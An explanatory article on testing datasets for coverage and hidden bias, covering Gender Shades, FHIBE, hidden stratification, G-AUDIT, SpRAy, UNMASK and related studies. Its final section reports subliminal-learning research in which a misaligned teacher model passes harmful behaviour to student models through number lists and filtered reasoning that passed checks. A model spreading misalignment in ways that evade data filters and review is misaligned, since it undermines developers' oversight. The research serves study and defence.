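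Some of the factors are continuous, and the method requires splitting them into a finite number of values, according to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023). The boundaries between these values matter. For example, if all the foggy images show roads with 300 metres of visibility, they fill the "fog" category but provide no evidence about fog so thick that the driver can see only 50 metres.

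Choosing data to cover combinations of properties also changes a dataset's proportions. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes test images chosen to include every combination of two, then three, then four properties. It reports that the selected images resembled the training data less at each step. Such a test is good for finding weak spots, but its average score needs reweighting to correct for the changed proportions.

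### Coverage without a list

All of these checks need recorded attributes, which many images lack. Distance-based coverage avoids this by using an existing network to turn each image into a list of d numbers, called features, so that similar images lie close together. The check then looks for images with few neighbours. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a dataset-testing toolkit, describes two ways to do this. The first uses a fixed radius:

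r = (1/√π) × [2k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n]^(1/d)

Here n is the number of images and Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. If the images were spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius r inside the cube would contain 2k of them on average. The method marks an image as uncovered if fewer than k others lie within distance r of it.

With 10,000 images, k = 20 and two features, r is about 0.036, which is a sensible neighbourhood. With 100 features, it is about 2.4. But two random points in a 100-dimensional cube are typically about 4.1 apart, so the method would mark nearly every image in a perfectly even dataset as uncovered. (The formula ignores the large part of each ball that lies outside the cube.)

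The second method measures each image's distance to its kth nearest neighbour and marks a preset percentage of the dataset as the most isolated images. This suits real data better. However, if the percentage is 1%, the method will mark 1% of any dataset, good or bad, so it can rank images by isolation but can't establish whether the dataset's coverage is adequate.

Both methods examine only the images in the dataset. DataEval gives the example of a vehicle dataset from urban, suburban and rural roads, all photographed in daylight. Every image can have plenty of neighbours, and the check can't mark night images as isolated because there are none. DataEval recommends also measuring what fraction of the available feature dimensions the data effectively use. A low fraction suggests that the dataset is narrow, but somebody still has to work out that it lacks night images.

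The results also depend on the network that produces the features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task. Images from two scanners can therefore lie close together in the feature space even if the difference between the scanners can make a classifier fail.

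### Gender Shades

Test data chosen deliberately to cover different groups has exposed failures that average scores hid. In 2017, several companies sold software that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two existing collections of test faces and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first collection and 7.4% of the second.

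The researchers built a more even collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had many women and whose populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types. These are the error rates of three commercial classifiers:

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
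|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

If IBM's error rate in each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate on the collection with 4.4% darker-skinned women would have been about 5%. Checking one attribute at a time would also have understated the problem, because IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

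Most of the darker-skinned people in the collection were African and most of the lighter-skinned people were European, so differences between the parliaments' photographs might have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits had consistent lighting and the members had a wide range of skin types. The three classifiers' error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8%, 33.1% and 36.0%. None of them made a mistake on the lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of these women, so by the 3/n rule a true error rate of up to about 11% is plausible.

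The study established that the classifiers failed on a particular group, but not why. The companies did not disclose their training data, and the researchers suggest that facial shape or styles of presenting gender may have mattered as well as skin colour. They also call their portraits an optimistic sample, because politicians pose for official photographs in good light, so error rates on ordinary snapshots would probably have been higher. The project no longer shares the original collection with other researchers. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European data protection law now covers many of the images.

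### A benchmark built with consent

Sony AI tried to build a broader image collection from people who had agreed to take part, and released it in November 2025 as the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), alongside a paper in *Nature*. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who can withdraw their pictures at any time. The collection covers more than 80 countries and areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). The records include each person's age, ancestry, pronouns and hairstyle, and the camera, lighting and weather. Developers may use the images to test models for bias but not to train ordinary models.

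Sony planned a roughly even spread across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, with about 40 people in each. The collection ended up with more younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry than planned, and fewer older people. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was roughly $74 an image, excluding the work of 25 staff.

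The extra attributes helped Sony AI find models that misgendered people because of their hairstyles and models that associated African ancestry with rural settings. A check limited to age, ancestry and pronouns could have measured a difference between groups without revealing that hairstyle was involved.

FHIBE has gaps, some of them deliberate. The project's leader explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team left out children to protect privacy and recorded pronouns rather than gender identity, which was more sensitive. Hutiri and Hoag add that participants had to pass a short English test, could not live in mainland China or in four US states, including California and Texas, and needed photographs from a fairly modern digital camera or phone. A category such as "older women of African ancestry" may therefore be full and still contain only English speakers who do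 paid work online.

### Hidden stratification

Medical datasets provide clear examples of categories that have enough data but the wrong mix of cases. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model can do well on the common kinds while missing others. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a model's performance differs between unlabelled subgroups in the data (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

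Their main case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed a model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then went through the pneumothorax cases in the test set and recorded which had drains:

| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Correct when the model reported pneumothorax |
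|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the condition than to a randomly chosen scan without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. Averaging the two rows by their shares gives about 0.91, so the overall figure and the rows may not be based on the same comparison scans. The model was worst on the untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

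A coverage check would have found plenty of pneumothorax cases. Even if somebody had recorded which patients had drains, the check might have passed, because a fifth of the cases in a large dataset can easily exceed a minimum of 30. The failure appears only when somebody measures accuracy separately for cases with and without drains.

The neglected subgroup can be large. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases. A model that detected abnormalities with an AUC of 0.91 overall scored 0.76 on these cases, partly because the original labels had marked only 60% of them as abnormal. Rarity and subtlety can also lower a model's performance on a subgroup. A hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, missing about four out of 38.

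Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label them, but they may leave out an important one, and new treatments can make the list obsolete. Experts can also review a model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice a pattern. The third way is to have software group the images by their features and compare error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. For the bone X-rays, metal implants appeared in 29% and 26% of cases respectively, so a reviewer would have learned very little from the comparison.

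Demographic records are a poor basis for a coverage check. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a model was more likely to miss abnormalities in mammograms with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. A dataset balanced on those three attributes could still contain too few distortions. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, which requires records that identify the subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the categories in developers' records.

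### Present but not learned

A network can also fail on cases that are in its training data. Suppose that 95% of 10,000 tank photographs were taken under cloud and 95% of 10,000 photographs of empty forest were taken in sunshine. Each of the rarer combinations, such as tanks in sunshine, has 500 examples, which is far above any usual minimum. But a network can classify 95% of the photographs correctly from the weather alone, so training does little to make it learn anything else. A measure of association can reveal this problem, while a count of examples can't. DataEval uses normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two attributes are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other. For tanks and weather here, it is about 0.71.

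Cody and colleagues tested how well coverage predicts errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it belonged to a set of digits with closed loops, how dark the image was, and its region in a learned feature space. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values appeared in the training data. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the covered images correctly and 18% of the others.

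The researchers present such results as a rebuttal to critics who had argued that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural images. The check did pick out harder images, but the evidence for using it as a general warning is weaker. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of the rotated images' pairs that were missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%. Accuracy did correlate with the reverse measure, which counts training pairs missing from the rotated images. That correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the feature-space region, because the other attributes hardly change when a digit is rotated. At 45 degrees, the 83% of images that were covered accounted for about three-quarters of the network's mistakes.

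## Can hidden bias be found by auditing a dataset?

In a dataset audit, auditors search the data, before or after training, for any pattern that could mislead a model. This is a broader search than a coverage check. Auditors can compare the dataset with similar ones, score the attributes in its records, or train a model on it and examine what the model has learned.

### Guessing where an image came from

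*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) describes a game called Name That Dataset. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 photo collections used in object recognition research, then tested whether it could identify which collection new images came from. If all 12 collections had been random samples of the same scenes, no classifier could have done better than guessing, which gives 8%. This one got 39% right, and its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training images.

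The collections had different purposes, such as showing whole scenes or single objects, which explains part of the result. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the collections. The classifier identified the source of 61% of the cars, compared with 20% expected from guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

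Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl). A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples without a time limit.

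Liu and He tested whether the network could be succeeding by memorising. They randomly divided YFCC images into three sets, so that the sets had no systematic differences, and trained the network to tell them apart. With 1,000 images per set, it classified every training image correctly but only about 33% of the held-out ones. With 100,000 per set, it could not learn even the training images. On the real collections, however, held-out accuracy rose with the number of training images.

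The collections might also have differed in some trivial technical way, such as how heavily their images were compressed. To disrupt such differences, Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or shrank them, in both training and testing. Even when the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the network identified the source of 68.4% of them.

They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 cases and between 62.8% and 72.1% in the other four. Those four were the only ones that included both DataComp and LAION, which are both drawn from Common Crawl. A classifier that always recognised the third collection but guessed between these two would score about 67%, so the network seems to have been barely able to distinguish them.

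*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes some of the differences in content. YFCC has unusually many outdoor scenes and people interacting, as you might expect of photos from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain more digital graphics. DataComp's images show the fewest different objects. This may be because its creators kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, in which case the filter carried over a bias from ImageNet.

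### Fingerprints in web text

Web text has similar traces, even when every corpus comes from the same crawl. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examines seven corpora that different teams filtered from Common Crawl. Three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, were cleaned with similar rules, but a small language model trained as a classifier still identified the source of 74.8% of their texts. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task with 100 texts.

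Mansour and Heckel then removed possible clues one at a time. Accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4% when they stripped out line breaks, lists and other formatting, and to 63.5% when they gave the classifier only the word counts for each text. When they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every text, accuracy was 83.2% if the rewriting kept the layout and 66.0% if the instructions discouraged formatting. Layout evidently matters a lot, but vocabulary and subject matter also differ between the datasets.

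The traces also appear in text generated by models trained on the data. The researchers had three language models, each trained on a single corpus, generate text from one starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the right corpus, compared with 89.8% of the original texts.

This gives outsiders a rough way to audit training data that a developer has not disclosed. Mansour and Heckel trained a model on seven known sources and sorted its output by source, and for most sources the estimated share was close to the true one. The classifier's main error was attributing some general Common Crawl text to C4, which is a subset of Common Crawl.

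### What the classifier's accuracy establishes

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish datasets P and Q, with equal numbers of test examples from each. Let S be all the examples that it assigns to P. It is right about a share P(S) of the examples from P and a share 1 − Q(S) of those from Q, so

accuracy = ½ × [P(S) + 1 − Q(S)]

and therefore

P(S) − Q(S) = 2 × accuracy − 1

For C4 and FineWeb, an accuracy of 88% means that the share of texts in S is 76 percentage points higher in C4 than in FineWeb. A result well above chance therefore proves that two datasets differ systematically.

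It doesn't establish which of them is wrong. C4 might be closer to the target population than FineWeb, or further from it, or they might be equally far from it in different directions. To find out, somebody would need a sample of the target population.

If the classifier does no better than chance, that is even weaker evidence, because the two datasets may share a bias. In the tank story, no classifier could have told the training photographs from the held-out ones, yet both sets had the same fault.

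The classifier may also be too weak to find a difference that exists. When Mansour and Heckel tried to distinguish GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same prompts, their usual classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A larger classifier was wrong only 30% of the time.

To test whether a difference between datasets does harm, researchers have trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Torralba and Efros did this with classifiers that find pictures containing cars. The classifiers' average score fell from 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on to 27.5% on the others. But scores also depend on how hard the test dataset is. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other datasets.

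For language models, Mansour and Heckel measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were picking from 30 equally likely tokens. A small model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new text from C4 and 54.8 on text from DCLM. A small model trained on DCLM had a perplexity of 32.3 on DCLM text. Part of that gap may be harmless, since the software that extracted DCLM's text often put blank lines between sentences, and a model trained on C4 would predict those blank lines poorly.

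A model trained on equal parts of all seven corpora came second on every one of them and first on two outside benchmarks. Liu and He similarly found that a mixture of six image collections gave the best average result. Mixing sources seems a sensible precaution even when nobody knows which one is biased, although it can't remove a bias that all of them share.

### G-AUDIT

An auditor looking for patterns that could mislead a model has to check how they relate to the label. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, does this for each attribute in a dataset's records. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) reason in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that an attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label ("utility") and a model can infer it from the input ("detectability"). The weather in the tank photographs met both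 conditions. The photographer's name might have predicted the label just as well, but it could not have become a shortcut unless something in the pictures showed who had taken them.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. DataEval uses a normalised form of the same measure, which gave a score of 0.71 for tanks and weather that matched 95% of the time. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for the number of values an attribute has, because an attribute with many values can look informative by chance.

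To measure detectability, the auditors divide the dataset into several parts. For each part, they train a network on all the other parts to predict the attribute A from the input, then apply it to the part they left out. Every example then has a prediction, Â, from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between A and Â, adjusted in the same way.

An attribute can seem detectable in the inputs only because it is correlated with the label. The team had shown this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). They invented an attribute and assigned it to some skin photographs, more often when the patient had cancer, without changing the images. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance because they could recognise signs of cancer. When the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the apparent detectability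 vanished. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each label if the label affects the input, as a disease affects a photograph.

If the input leads to the label instead, controlling for the label can create a false connection. Suppose injuries and disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so the two appear linked. G-AUDIT doesn't control for the label in tasks such as predicting deaths from hospital records.

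The control also fails in the most extreme case. Every tank in the story appeared under cloud, so the weather never varied among the tank photographs, and no experiment on them could establish whether a network can detect the weather. The utility score would still be at its maximum, which should be enough to alert an auditor to the problem.

### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues ran the method on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the task of separating malignant from benign ones:

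| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three top-ranked attributes have nothing to do with cancer. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, yet a network could still infer the original height and width. The team suspects that these attributes reflect the type of camera or the clinic. An auditor who examined only sex and skin colour, two commonly suspected sources of bias, would have found almost nothing.

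With two equally common labels, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a yes/no mark that agrees with the label about 63% of the time. To estimate how much harm such a weak association could do, the team added an artificial, easily visible mark to the training images and varied how closely it followed the label. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of the top attributes in the table, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the original association held. This is a worst case, since few real changes in data would reverse a pattern completely.

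The method also works on text and tables. One dataset contained 5,201 extracts from medical notes that might stigmatise patients. On two of its three tasks, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Results could still differ by race or sex, because some specialties see very different patients. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the children in paediatrics were Black. In a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A model could learn which tests a hospital tends to order instead of how ill its patients are.

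Pavlak and colleagues tested the earlier version on artifacts they had planted. It detected 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and strength. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the models. This is a good detection rate, but the researchers knew which attribute to test each time.

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it could have automatically found the chest drains that helped a model to recognise collapsed lungs, but nobody had recorded the drains until a radiologist did so by hand. For the same reason, the method cannot detect unlabelled subtypes of a disease. In the skin-lesion audit, the team also had to exclude every image with a missing attribute, and the excluded images may differ from the rest.

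A high score does not prove a fault either, because a feature that doctors rightly use for diagnosis should have both high utility and high detectability. Somebody with medical knowledge therefore has to go through the ranking and decide which attributes are legitimate.

### Looking for shortcuts in a trained model

When the records are poor, auditors can train a model first and then examine how it reaches its answers. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) calculates how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output, which gives a heatmap for every image. Software then groups the heatmaps by similarity, and a person inspects the groups. If the heatmaps for one group of horse photographs all highlight a copyright tag in the corner, the network has probably learned to recognise the tag.

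Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how reliably SpRAy can separate images by the shortcut they contain. For four of their five tasks, they built two datasets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, so each label had ten exceptions. In the asymmetric version, one label had ten exceptions and the other was evenly divided. The fifth task used a medical dataset with a natural imbalance. The percentages are the shares of images that SpRAy placed correctly, from its worst group to its best:

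| Task | Shortcut | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 20–99% | No usable groups |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 73–100%, for one label only | 65–100% |
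| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63–97% (natural data) | – |

SpRAy worked well on the squares, the simplest images, but did not produce a complete set of usable groups for four of the nine datasets. Some of these failures involved seriously harmful shortcuts. In the asymmetric version of the smiling task, the network classified only 1% of its worst group correctly, yet Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable groups from SpRAy.

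The successes also took a lot of human effort. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the groups by eye. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt someone without that knowledge could do as well.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features other than the planted shortcuts. In the symmetric tissue dataset, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, and in the blond dataset it sorted faces by background colour. These groupings counted as false alarms, but an auditor of a real dataset might have wanted to know about either one. The black bars appeared with only one label, and background colour probably correlated with hair colour by chance in such a small sample.

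### Audits of text and sound

A language model can propose suspicious patterns in text, but the trained classifier may not use them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that tests both whether a pattern is present in the data and whether the classifier relies on it. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes possible patterns as short programs, such as a check for the word "never". The system runs each program on two separate parts of the data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in both. Another model then edits the examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier becomes less confident in the associated label, it was relying on the pattern.

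The researchers tried this on the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical test. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a version with better pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, even though this raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

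In two collections of film reviews, 13 patterns were strongly associated with positive or negative reviews and frequent enough to test. The classifiers relied on none of them in the editing test, but an audit based only on these statistics would have flagged all 13. G-AUDIT's scores also describe the data before anyone has trained a model for the task, which is a reason to treat them as leads to follow up.

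UNMASK also misses some patterns. In online comments labelled as toxic or not, it found patterns mentioning six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, but it missed the other two, men and women. It can't find a shortcut based on topic or writing style unless somebody can express it as a simple program. The edits are also imperfect. Of 100 that were checked, 94 preserved the correct answer. An edit often removed several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

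In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained audio classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Their method isolates the moments that most affect the classifier's output, uses six audio models to describe them, and reports a description if at least three models agree.

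Four of the five classifiers had learned the accompanying sound as a shortcut. The worst affected was meant to recognise liquids, and its average recall fell from 84.7% to 57.9% on recordings without a woman's voice. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. It labelled the fourth, wind behind birdsong, only as "Continuous Sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to identify it. The fifth classifier had not learned to recognise dogs by the ticking of clocks, and the method correctly did not report clocks. But it also reported "Explosion" for one set of applause recordings and "Sneezing" for some dogs, apparently because the audio models had misidentified the sounds.

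### Traces of the camera

Heatmaps and descriptions both depend on a person recognising what is wrong, so they are little help with traces that people can't perceive, such as the marks that a camera or a compression program leaves in an image's pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that widely used vision encoders (networks that turn images into features for other software) retain these traces.

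The researchers attribute this to patterns in the training data. In a large collection of web images, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from the action. A network can then use signs of a long lens as evidence of football.

To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet, assigning each class its own compression setting and varying how many images used their class's setting. The more closely compression matched class, the more the trained network's answers depended on compression. The network also became better at identifying the make of camera, although the researchers had not linked camera make to class. When compression was unrelated to class, the network could detect the compression setting only slightly better than chance.

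The natural association in ImageNet is very weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, it measures 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one, and networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to such traces. G-AUDIT could in principle find associations like these, but only where the camera settings are recorded. Only about 40 million of the roughly two billion images in the web collection have that record.

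### How much a clean audit is worth

Confirming one shortcut proves that a dataset can mislead a model, but a search that finds none has several possible explanations. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on examples of good and bad chatbot answers, none of the 95 candidate patterns in one subset passed the statistical test. They note that the subset may have had no superficial patterns, or only ones that their programs could not express.

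A dataset can pass an audit and still contain a serious shortcut. Suppose that 100 of 200 datasets contain one, and that an audit finds three out of four shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. It will clear the 100 sound datasets and 25 of the others, so 20% of the datasets it clears will still have a shortcut. The three-in-four rate comes from the audio study, which had only four cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. At 19%, the audit would miss 81 of the 100 shortcuts, and 45% of the datasets it cleared would have one.

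Even a large trial would measure success only on shortcuts that researchers had planted or already knew about, so nobody can calculate the success rate for biases that no one has thought of. Torralba and Efros pointed out in 2011 that measuring a dataset's bias properly would require comparing it with the real visual world. The only way to do that is to collect another dataset, which could be biased too.

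## Can data pass on a bias that no single example shows?

Auditors usually look for an identifiable pattern, such as a copyright tag in a photograph or the word "never" in a sentence. A language model's output can carry a bias without any such pattern, and language models now write much of the text that developers use to train other models, such as the synthetic data for Olmo 3. They can produce worked solutions and practice conversations in quantities that few developers could afford to commission from people. Developers also use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model, often to get a cheaper version of the teacher.

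Teacher models make mistakes, and some have faults that developers don't want a student model to copy. Developers therefore discard wrong answers, check the rest for harmful content and train the student on what is left. This relies on the assumption that a student can learn a trait only from text in which the trait appears.

### Owls and number sequences

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that data can pass on a bias that no single example shows. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages) telling it to love owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that was not a plain list in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, without the prompt, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little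 further.

The researchers repeated this with other animals and with trees. When they asked the students about their favourites, the students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose training numbers came from a teacher with no favourite. These figures come from Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature* that April. The control students were needed to check whether fine-tuning on any numbers makes a model's answers drift towards owls.

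The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and it could pass on harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made one teacher misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers would not want. Students trained on this teacher's number lists also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only what was correct and looked aligned. The student still became misaligned, whereas students of aligned teachers did not.

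Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed anything. Language models could not reliably detect the traits, either when prompted to classify the data or when given the examples in their prompts. The researchers also read many examples and found no sign of the traits.

The study left open whether traits more complex than a favourite animal could spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) have since transferred such traits, including skills, although no student matched its teacher.

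### Why a shared starting point matters

A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so changing its answers about owls also slightly changes which numbers it chooses. Training a copy to match those numbers can then partly reproduce the original change.

A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to illustrate this. Suppose its output on number questions is a + b, and its tendency to answer "owl" is a. Both weights start at 0, and somebody makes the teacher by raising a to 1:

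| Model | a | b | Output on numbers (a + b) | Tendency to answer "owl" (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student, trained only to match the teacher's numbers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The student's error depends only on a + b, so training raises both weights equally until they add up to 1. That gives the student half the teacher's tendency to answer "owl", although no training example mentioned owls. If the number output depended instead on b and a third weight, c, the student could match the numbers perfectly without changing a.

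Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

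s = ηJᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's shows whether the two point in similar directions:

d · s = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher, whatever the input. This requires both to have started from the same weights; otherwise J would describe a different network and have no fixed relation to d. The theorem also covers only a single small step and sets no minimum size for the effect, so we can't use it to predict whether a real student will end up naming owls.

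Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. In an earlier experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, a student learned to recognise handwritten 3s without training on any pictures of them. But that student did learn from the teacher's scores for "3" on pictures of other digits, which contain information about what a 3 looks like. Cloud and colleagues' student learned to classify digits without training on any pictures of digits or any of the teacher's scores for digits. It trained only on the teacher's other outputs.

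Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a more specific explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They recorded a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, with and without a prompt such as "You love cats." The average difference between the two sets of activations is called a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as this vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. The explanation also predicts when a trait will fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals that the team tried in one model, adding the steering vector directly never produced the preference, and neither did training on the teacher's numbers.

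### Transfer between different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did affect students built on GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI had trained both models from the same earlier version. This pattern is good evidence that the numbers have no meaning that any model could pick up.

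Later work found that sharing a base model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models whose developers had deliberately varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
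|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely push any percentage in the middle column above 5%, so some transfer between unrelated models is real. The transfer is weak, and the last column makes it look stronger than it is by leaving out the students that did not beat the controls. Most of these models have 160 million weights, far fewer than the models people use every day.

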